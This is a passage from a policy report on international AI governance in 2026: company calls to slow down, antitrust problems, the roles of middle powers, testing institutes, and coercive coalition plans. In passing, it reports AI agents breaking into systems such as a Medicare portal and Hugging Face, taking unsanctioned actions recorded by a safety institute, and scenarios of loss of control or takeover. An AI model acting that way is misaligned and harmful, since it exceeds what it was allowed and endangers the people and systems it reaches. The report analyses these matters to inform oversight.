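Mengesha admits that companies could file impressive plans they don't intend to follow. They could also influence the choice of scenarios. Mengesha replies that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later, and that countries can start separately if they use compatible procedures. No one has tried the registry, so this argument is untested. It is more convincing for the plans, which take little effort to write, than for the bonds, which would probably need legislation. Companies can supply the contents of the registry, but someone else needs to run it.

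### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei made the same request on 12 September. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the break-in at Hugging Face showed what a badly controlled group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan began with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian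 governments. He wanted developers to take longer over safeguards but not to stop training models. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI need not wait for one. On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the executives had agreed to slow down and that paying customers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask for regulation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman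 Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements. The court would have to decide whether endorsing a rival's essay counts as an agreement.

Specialists disagree more about the remedy for antitrust risk than about the problem itself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter joint testing and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, has published proposals for safe harbours, which would protect defined kinds of cooperation. Another Lawfare article says the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

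Clearer guidance from regulators would probably be enough for sharing information, which the Forum's members have done since 2025 under rules meant to comply with antitrust law. A joint limit on the pace of development is much closer to what the law forbids. An American waiver would not resolve the legal problem in Europe, where companies have nobody to ask for one, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

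Regulation that applied to every developer would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with one another. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits on AI that improves itself. President Trump had already dismissed the September calls, and Senator Josh Hawley had told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption.

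The companies are building institutions without legal force. Six of them, including Nvidia, signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set rules for testing and incident reporting and certify auditors. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, and that an earlier version with federal oversight stalled inside the administration. FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires most of them to belong and a federal agency supervises it. Without similar backing, a developer could leave the new authority if it disliked a decision.

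### Competition, investors and governments

Developers' commitments often depend on what their competitors do. Under its safety framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours, and Mengesha finds a similar condition in Anthropic's policy. No company wants to lose customers over a precaution that others ignore. But stabilising leadership requires somebody to keep its safeguards when others don't, and these clauses let developers relax theirs.

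Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practices to attract staff and customers. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence that this can happen. Amodei concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

Investors may limit how long a company can hold back. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, is a public benefit corporation, so its managers must consider wider interests as well as profit. It has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*). That stake would be worth almost $90 billion at the company's value after its first day of trading, about $1.75 trillion. Even a small part of this could pay for joint testing for decades, but the fund's announced purposes are much broader than safety,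 and its value depends on Anthropic's commercial success. Independent research also depends on the commercial success of AI companies. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, relies on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of philanthropic funding depends on AI companies' share listings.

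Foreign governments also have to consider that these companies are American. Amodei wants safety talks with China but also wants to keep export controls, so his plan looks to Beijing like part of an American strategy. The others who joined his September appeal are subject to the same American orders that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so a purely domestic slowdown would not be enough.

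### DuPont and the ozone treaty

Companies have sometimes come to support treaties that restricted their own products. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed regulation for more than a decade. It cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further American rules began to look unlikely.

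DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported an international limit on CFCs. The science had become more worrying, and the company faced possible American rules that would not apply to its foreign competitors. It believed it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but they would cost more, and few customers would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. A treaty would create a market for the substitutes and bind DuPont's competitors too.

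In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In early March 1988 DuPont still told American senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

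DuPont's support made the Montreal Protocol easier to reach and strengthen, but governments supplied the threat of regulation and the penalties for staying out. AI companies have a similar interest in rules on testing and incident reporting, because they already bear some of the costs and would like competitors to bear them too. Critics of Amodei's proposals attribute them to the same motive and call them a cartel, since smaller developers may struggle to comply. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies themselves (Fortune, 2026).

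The comparison with DuPont is much weaker for a cap on training. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell their replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier models for most of their income and have no substitute to sell. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have other large businesses, so a cap would threaten less of their income, but they have invested heavily in data centres that a cap might leave underused.

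## Roles middle powers can take: convening, testing, mediating and setting rules

Companies can write standards and give evaluators access, but governments have to agree on common rules, give them legal force and check the results. Middle powers can do some of this without building frontier models, much as Australia organised the suppliers of chemical weapons ingredients. In AI, they have mostly tried to convene governments, test models, mediate between rivals and set rules. These roles cost far less than funding an entire measure.

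### Convening: the September leaders' call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Støre said warnings from people in AI companies had prompted it, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands.

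1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

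A convener makes it easier for other governments to act. A country that acts alone in demanding access to American models risks an argument with Washington, but it is less exposed if it makes the demand with nineteen others. An agreed text also saves each government from drafting its own.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The other European signatories were the leaders of Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova. Leaders or foreign ministers also signed for Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

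The United States, China, Britain, France and India were absent, and Japan and South Korea were not on the first list. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some absentees may have preferred to lead their own initiatives. France had arranged a Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September, and Britain wanted to develop standards through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Competition between conveners is a common problem because officials end up negotiating several similar texts and can put off acting on any of them.

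Stubb hopes to bring in the United States and China. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown. Stubb would personally like a UN body similar to the IAEA, but left the body's form open because some governments distrust the UN. This made the text easier to sign but vaguer. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding, creates no agency and sets no capability thresholds.

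### What followed by December

Nine more countries soon signed, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. Stubb and Støre met virtually on 28 October to discuss how to advance the call. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot for sharing incident reports securely. He wanted it to include near misses, which the aviation industry studies to prevent accidents.

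President Macron then hosted a meeting in Paris on 9 November, which most of the roughly 50 participants joined by video. Nine governments and nine companies signed the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The American Treasury secretary took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

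The Paris text is more specific than the September one. Developers promised to keep ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. On incidents, they promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

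CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but told Global News that such agreements fail without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The Élysée's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

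Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected to the whole approach, arguing in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking, and that the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

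He is probably right about how long a treaty would take, since nuclear safeguards developed slowly. But existing law may not work as well as he expects. Hacking laws usually require intent, which a prosecutor might struggle to prove when an AI agent broke in without anyone telling it to. Enforcement in Brussels or Washington would also do little to get warnings to Kenya or Australia. However, governments can enforce the laws they have while they negotiate, and a government that signs appeals but doesn't enforce its own laws gives others little reason to follow it.

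The two initiatives show that middle powers can assemble governments quickly, and that France could also get leading American companies to sign. They are weak evidence that others will follow middle powers' lead, because signatories have not yet had to change much. Neither initiative appears to have produced a working reporting scheme by early December.

### Canada and the landmine treaty

Canada once took a convening role much further. In May 1996, governments meeting in Geneva failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines, partly because they worked by consensus, so any one of them could block it. Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa that October. At the end of that conference, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated.

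The deadline worked. Austria drafted a text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. The United States joined these talks but wanted an exception for mines in Korea and more time to comply. The other governments refused, so the United States did not sign. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of voluntary organisations, kept up public pressure throughout and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams.

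More than 160 countries eventually joined the treaty, and members have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. The United States also largely stopped using them, but this is only partial evidence of the treaty's influence because Congress had already banned exports in 1992.

Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out too, and their absence did more damage when security worsened. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. In 2024 the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. The following year Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw, arguing that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was free to use against them. Finland, Estonia and Latvia were among the first countries to sign the September call on AI.

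Middle powers could borrow several parts of Canada's method: working with willing countries, giving nobody a veto and setting a date before the text exists. The September and Paris texts have no such date. A treaty on testing or incident reporting could do some good without the great powers, just as a country that cleared its own minefields saved lives whether or not Russia did the same.

A limit on frontier training differs from the landmine ban in two ways. Most of the governments that banned landmines gave up a weapon they owned or could easily buy, whereas the countries behind the AI call have no frontier developers to restrain. Many generals also thought they could manage without landmines, while few people in Washington or Beijing think they could manage without AI.

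### Testing models that others build

A public testing institute lets a government assess a model without relying on what the developer tells it. If several institutes use the same methods, small countries can learn from tests they could not afford to run. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the leading example.

The institute publishes its findings and some of its tools. Other institutes and companies use Inspect, its free software for building and running tests. In 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It has also disclosed failures in its own tests, which a company might have been tempted to keep quiet about. Schwab and colleagues cite its July 2026 account of 19 occasions, over ten test runs, on which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or systems.

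The institute's access to new models has been less reliable than its funding. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says Anthropic therefore stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. Washington reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

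Narayan was confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models. But when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that countries relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The June export order had already shut British researchers out of one model. The institute has plenty of skill and money, but its most valuable work needs permission from a government that withdrew it twice in four months.

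In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched a network of AI safety institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the Paris signatories said it could help make test results comparable.

Making test results comparable across institutes is difficult. In one early exercise, members ran the same tests on one of Meta's open models and found that small differences in method could change the results. If two institutes disagree about whether a model can write malicious software, a minister needs to know whether the model or the method explains the difference. Later exercises tested AI agents in several languages, which is useful because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili.

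The network could also test open-weight models without asking anyone's permission. Members could examine the strongest Chinese models this way, even though China does not belong to the network, and even if the United States restricted access to American models. But they would usually be testing a model after its release, when nobody can recall it.

Finland and Estonia asked the EU to build an independent ability to evaluate the most advanced models and to plan its response to serious incidents, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary proposed a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, along with a team of evaluators who already have security clearance. Arranging clearance during an emergency could take months, so it is sensible to do it beforehand.

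Even good access does not give a tester power over a release. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions lacked the authority to act on its findings. A developer can still release a model that testers have warned about. This may be an acceptable trade-off while access is voluntary, because companies would probably share less with a body that could block their releases. But the institute's warnings matter only if a regulator, a customer or the developer itself responds to them.

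### Mediating between Washington and Beijing

Mediators help rivals discuss subjects that would be awkward to raise directly. They can provide a neutral venue, propose wording that neither side has to attribute to the other, and keep experts in contact when official relations break down. Singapore is well placed to do this because it has close ties with both the United States and China.

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from leading American companies and from Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides technical work into assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Researchers with very different political views could agree on most of this because the document listed questions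 to study and did not tell any government what to do.

This also limited what the meeting could achieve. A list of research priorities does not commit anyone to share results, and participants spoke for themselves rather than for their governments. When the two governments wanted to discuss AI incidents in September 2026, they talked directly, in New York and Washington. A mediator is more likely to be useful when those talks stall, or for work that neither rival would trust the other to do.

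*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a theory of why such work might grow. It studies "technological swing states" such as South Korea, Singapore and India, which are middle powers with real technical capacity and enough political flexibility to work with both the United States and China.

The argument starts from the difficulty of understanding AI models. Even someone with full access to a model's weights may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have tools for explaining an output afterwards, but different tools can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Tran expects this opacity to last because companies have little incentive to fix it if doing so slows them down, and governments increasingly treat details about models as security secrets.

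Regulators then have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators can approve a drug based on trials without knowing exactly how it works. The organisations that run the procedures gain influence, especially when the great powers cannot verify each other's capabilities or promises. A state that both the United States and China trust could certify a model, or translate between American and Chinese requirements.

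Tran describes three strategies for turning this position into influence. A state can use delay and hedging, putting off a choice between competing systems. It can use selective alignment, working with one power on some issues and with the other power on different ones. It can also use normative intermediation, helping to connect the two sides' standards.

The theory explains why a country with no frontier developer might matter to verification, and it fits Bucknall and colleagues' finding that verification is one of the better subjects for cooperation between rivals. But three examples can only illustrate a mechanism. A certifier also faces the same technical problem as everyone else. Singapore could not certify an American model that the US government would not let it examine, and China would have to believe that Singapore had not overlooked something to please an important security partner.

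The strategies differ in how much they help cooperation. Hedging protects the state that does it, but partners cannot base plans on a country deliberately keeping its options open. Only normative intermediation clearly provides something others can use.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also offered to act as an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of principles for frontier AI, and plans to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. The G20 has a considerable advantage over the September group because it includes both the United States and China. Britain has more technical expertise to offer than Singapore, but China may doubt the neutrality of a close American ally whose testers need American permission. Britain may therefore be better at persuading the United States than at mediating between the two powers.

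### Setting rules for models built elsewhere

The EU is the strongest rule-setter among the middle powers because it can set conditions for access to a large market. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

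Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Under the code, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it. OpenAI knew of the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. If its agent had broken into a European health portal in the same way, and the breach had counted as serious, the Commission could have expected a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before Australia received one. It is less clear how far the Act covers models that a developer has used only internally.

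Whether European rules protect people elsewhere depends on what the rules require. Schwab and colleagues present both the argument that developers will apply the code everywhere and a more sceptical one. According to the sceptical argument, European privacy law changed companies' behaviour abroad because they had to rebuild their data systems, and keeping a weaker version for other markets made little sense. With AI, by contrast, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full safety documents.

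Each argument can be right about different duties. If the EU makes a developer train a model to refuse dangerous requests, users in Kenya will probably benefit too. But if the EU requires an incident report, the developer can send it only to the Commission. Europe's influence on incident reporting therefore depends partly on whether the Commission shares the reports with others.

### What twenty jurisdictions have on paper

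Schwab and colleagues provide the best available picture of rule-setting outside the two great powers. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation and verification, prohibitions with ways of detecting breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. They recorded each provision separately, including those in draft legislation, as of 30 July 2026, and noted where they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule. Local experts helped check the results.

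Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one provision in three or more of the four areas, and eleven had at least one in all four. Coverage was often thin, since only five had more than one provision in every area. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predated the technology, and incident reports usually went through channels built for other purposes, such as cybersecurity or banking.

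The rules also tend to apply late. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Most duties fall on the companies that use AI rather than those that build the models, so a hospital might have to report a failure that only the developer could explain.

The study is a working paper, and because it counts provisions, a minor clause can carry the same weight as a major duty. But it also records which provisions are confirmed to be absent, which makes it more useful than a list of laws because a government can see which gaps it shares with others. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps at home, without first agreeing on which AI capabilities to prohibit internationally.

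The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can restrain frontier developers at all. He points out that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, that enforcing it against American companies is politically risky, and that Washington will not accept foreign limits on its developers. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI in their own countries. This is good advice for most small markets, but it would leave them with little protection if a model that nobody there uses breaks into their systems.

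New rule-setters may also come from outside the rich countries. Among the countries in the study, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. International negotiations have often left such countries out. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation, helped to negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, but none were from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia. Governments that did not help write a rule have less reason to adopt it and may write incompatible rules of their own.

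### Matching roles to countries

A country should be careful about combining these roles. Testing and rule-setting go together fairly well because a regulator needs technical evidence, but companies may tell a tester less if it can punish them. Mediation is harder to combine with either. If Singapore threatened Chinese developers with fines, for example, it would have more trouble hosting their researchers. The matches below are judgements based on the record up to December 2026.

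| Role | Best-placed countries | What they have shown | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Finland and Norway, with France and Canada | They gathered governments quickly, and France also brought in companies | Signatories endorse a text and change little, or conveners compete |
| Testing | Britain, with Japan and Singapore | Britain has tested models before release, and all three belong to the institutes' network | The tester loses access or has no power to act on its findings |
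| Mediating | Singapore, with South Korea and India as possible partners | Singapore got American and Chinese researchers to agree on research priorities | The rivals talk directly, or one doubts the mediator's neutrality |
| Setting rules | The EU, with Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria developing their own | The EU has binding duties for developers, backed by fines | Governments delay enforcement, or companies comply only in that market |

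## Whether middle powers can press the United States and China

Convening, testing, mediating and even rule-setting depend heavily on the goodwill of governments and companies. Some people think middle powers should penalise those that refuse to cooperate. The most ambitious plan, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, is for an agreement under which middle powers would deter everyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence.

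### The case for pressure

The argument starts with the claim that if AI research is automated and the best AI makes the fastest improvements, the leading country's advantage will keep growing until nobody can resist it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper from the same group, predicts that such a race will end in one of three ways. One country could gain decisive power over all the others. People could lose control of the AI, leaving humanity extinct or permanently powerless. Or a country falling behind could attack the leader while it still had the chance, starting a major war.

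Middle powers do badly in every case. They have little chance of winning the race, and none of them can stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat is hard to believe when nobody can say which research step would trigger it.

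That leaves backing a superpower and hoping it wins the AI race, which the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would also have to keep control of its AI and avoid a catastrophic war. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower later ignored its sovereignty.

If these premises are right, a middle power has little to lose by joining a coalition that might fail. But a government has far more to lose if it expects slower progress or could accept American dominance. The paper acknowledges that the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate research.

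### How the coalition would escalate

The proposed agreement has three levels of pressure.

1. Trade restrictions: members would control exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members.
2. Rising penalties: as a country pursued more dangerous research without accepting verification, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
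3. Self-defence: members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right to defend themselves.

Members would agree on the red lines and responses in advance and act together. The target would then know what to expect and would find it harder to single out one member for retaliation. The target could escape the penalties by accepting a verification system like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. They expected the United States and China to lead that system, but Conjecture and ControlAI want to force both countries into it.

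The agreement would take effect only once its members together accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This is a sensible way to address free-riding, because no government has to confront a superpower until enough others have signed.

The population threshold is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have roughly 30% of world output but only about 9% of the world's population. To meet it, they would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

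### What members would risk

Import restrictions would cut members' companies and hospitals off from the best American models before Washington had conceded anything. The United States could retaliate through trade, finance or security, and many likely members depend on it for their defence. At the last level, members would risk war with a nuclear power.

Conjecture and ControlAI hope that early adoption would make the extreme measures unnecessary. But they also expect that a superpower that believes superintelligence is close would accept enormous temporary losses, so even complete isolation might not stop it. Economic pressure would therefore work best while the danger still seemed distant, which is when governments are least likely to accept the costs.

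In an online discussion, a critic of the plan pointed out that Washington could privately press members one at a time and reward those that left early. One of the people behind the proposal conceded that the first version did not deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties might keep members in the group, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

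MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, argues that a halt can work even if some countries don't join, provided those that do control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. A coalition of middle powers might control most of the factories, but the United States has most of the cloud computing and designs most of the chips.

### Leicht's objection

Leicht rejects the whole approach in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, which dates from early 2026 at the latest, before the June export order and the disclosures about AI intrusions. He calls the Conjecture and ControlAI paper "admirably honest" about what coercion would require, but thinks the plan could not win support because members would risk everything, have no way to back down and gain a great deal by defecting.

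He argues that outside pressure on frontier developers has stopped working. European privacy law succeeded partly because officials could build it up before many politicians paid attention, and each later attempt at regulation meets opposition sooner. A developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can now ask the US government to intervene. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to welcome foreign regulation either.

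Leicht also thinks the pressure backfires. American safety advocates have to answer the charge that they want to import European rules. In middle powers, ministers distrust advisers who would use scarce national bargaining power for a global cause. He notes that safety advocates have been reluctant to support European computing projects because these might add another competitor to the race.

Leicht would rather advocates helped middle powers protect themselves. Criminals will target rich populations whose governments are slow to prepare, and a government that can't regulate a model has good reason to pay for defences against it. Middle powers also need a plan for when AI moves income from their workers to American companies they cannot tax. Leicht thinks middle powers might influence frontier development after all if they became strong enough.

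### How the objection has held up

The US government's behaviour since then mostly supports his view that it won't accept foreign limits. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) quotes President Trump's reason for not working more closely with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

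The United States has made some concessions, though. It agreed to an incident channel with China and restored British testers' access to new models, but neither concession limited what American developers could build. China probably got the channel because it is a serious rival, and Britain regained access by asking as an ally, without making threats.

MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios also told other countries to legislate for their own people. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose something similar on a larger scale. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. Formally, each country would regulate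 only its own market. But Leicht argues that developers can't build a separate product for each market, so conditions on sales would in effect govern development too. Washington may well see it the same way. Nobody has yet tried this with a combined market that large.

The September leaders' statement weakens a different part of the objection. Leicht wrote that most of the powerful people making decisions about AI had probably never heard of an earlier UN appeal for red lines, but presidents and prime ministers launched this one themselves, and more than 30 leaders had endorsed it by late October. The statement contained no threats and did not ask for a slowdown, so it is little evidence of whether the signatories would accept retaliation. Støre, who launched it with Stubb, hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the issue, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței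 artificiale „sub control uman”*. The United States belongs to both groups, so he was relying on persuasion.

It is harder to judge whether foreign pressure harms American safety advocates, because nobody seems to have measured it. Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" is the kind of reaction Leicht feared. But Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged international cooperation at the same Security Council meeting, which makes the idea harder to dismiss as European. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) notes that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi Jinping's.

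Leicht's advice to follow the national interest still looks sound, but since the Medicare breach that interest has plainly included getting prompt incident reports from foreign developers as well as improving defences at home. Britain may pursue both. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that the government plans to strengthen cyber defences and consider a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents.

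### The strategies compared

Middle powers could pool their control points and use them to bargain, build a frontier laboratory together, or accept dependence and concentrate on using AI well. The table splits bargaining into two strategies, one for gaining access to models and one for securing safety terms.

| Strategy | Main cost | Weakest assumption | Incentive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool control points for access | Lost sales and American retaliation | Suppliers will stay united under pressure | A private access deal |
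| Pool control points for safety terms | The same, and possibly worse access | Washington values supplies more than freedom to develop | A private deal, while others keep pressing for safety |
| Joint frontier laboratory | About $500 billion over four years | The United States will keep selling it chips | American investment or exemptions for a country that leaves |
| Dependence and adoption | Payments to foreign suppliers and exposure to cut-offs | Suppliers will keep supplying | No coalition to leave, but countries compete for better terms |

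### Pooling control points

Drawing on an article by Judith Dada in *The Economist*, the blogger guywj lists what middle powers could contribute. The list includes the Dutch, South Korean and Japanese positions in the chip industry, energy from Canada and Norway, industrial data from Germany, and talent and security expertise from Britain. ASML's experience suggests that controlling one essential technology gives a small ally little protection from pressure, but several countries acting together might withstand more.

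The coalition might still fail even if its members are fairly reliable. Suppose six suppliers must all hold firm for it to succeed. Each loses 4 units by resisting pressure and gains 10 if the coalition succeeds. Washington offers one of them a private deal worth 3 units. If that country thinks each of the other five is 95% likely to hold firm, independently of the others, there is a 77% chance that they all will. Staying is then worth 10 × 0.77 − 4, or 3.7 units, so it stays. If it thinks each is only 90% likely to hold firm, the chance falls to 59% and staying is worth 1.9 units, so it takes the deal.

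Countries can also lose control points through ordinary business deals. Chatham House describes Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind as a major strategic loss for Britain. It recommends that governments review foreign investment and block purchases of strategic AI assets.

Bargaining with China would be harder in some ways. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, so it can't threaten to end those sales. Middle powers could still offer or withhold maintenance of older machines, though Washington would object to any offer that strengthened Chinese chipmaking. They can't withdraw Chinese open-weight models from circulation or collect payment for them. China does say it wants common rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called in September for a global governance framework "at an early date", so middle powers could ask him which duties China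 would accept for its own developers.

### Bargaining for access or for safety

A plan published by Forethought, a research organisation, shows how far the two aims can diverge. Under the plan, middle powers would help the United States beat China and would demand continued access to frontier AI in return. They would build data centres for American developers, invest in those companies and use their models widely. If the United States denied them access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

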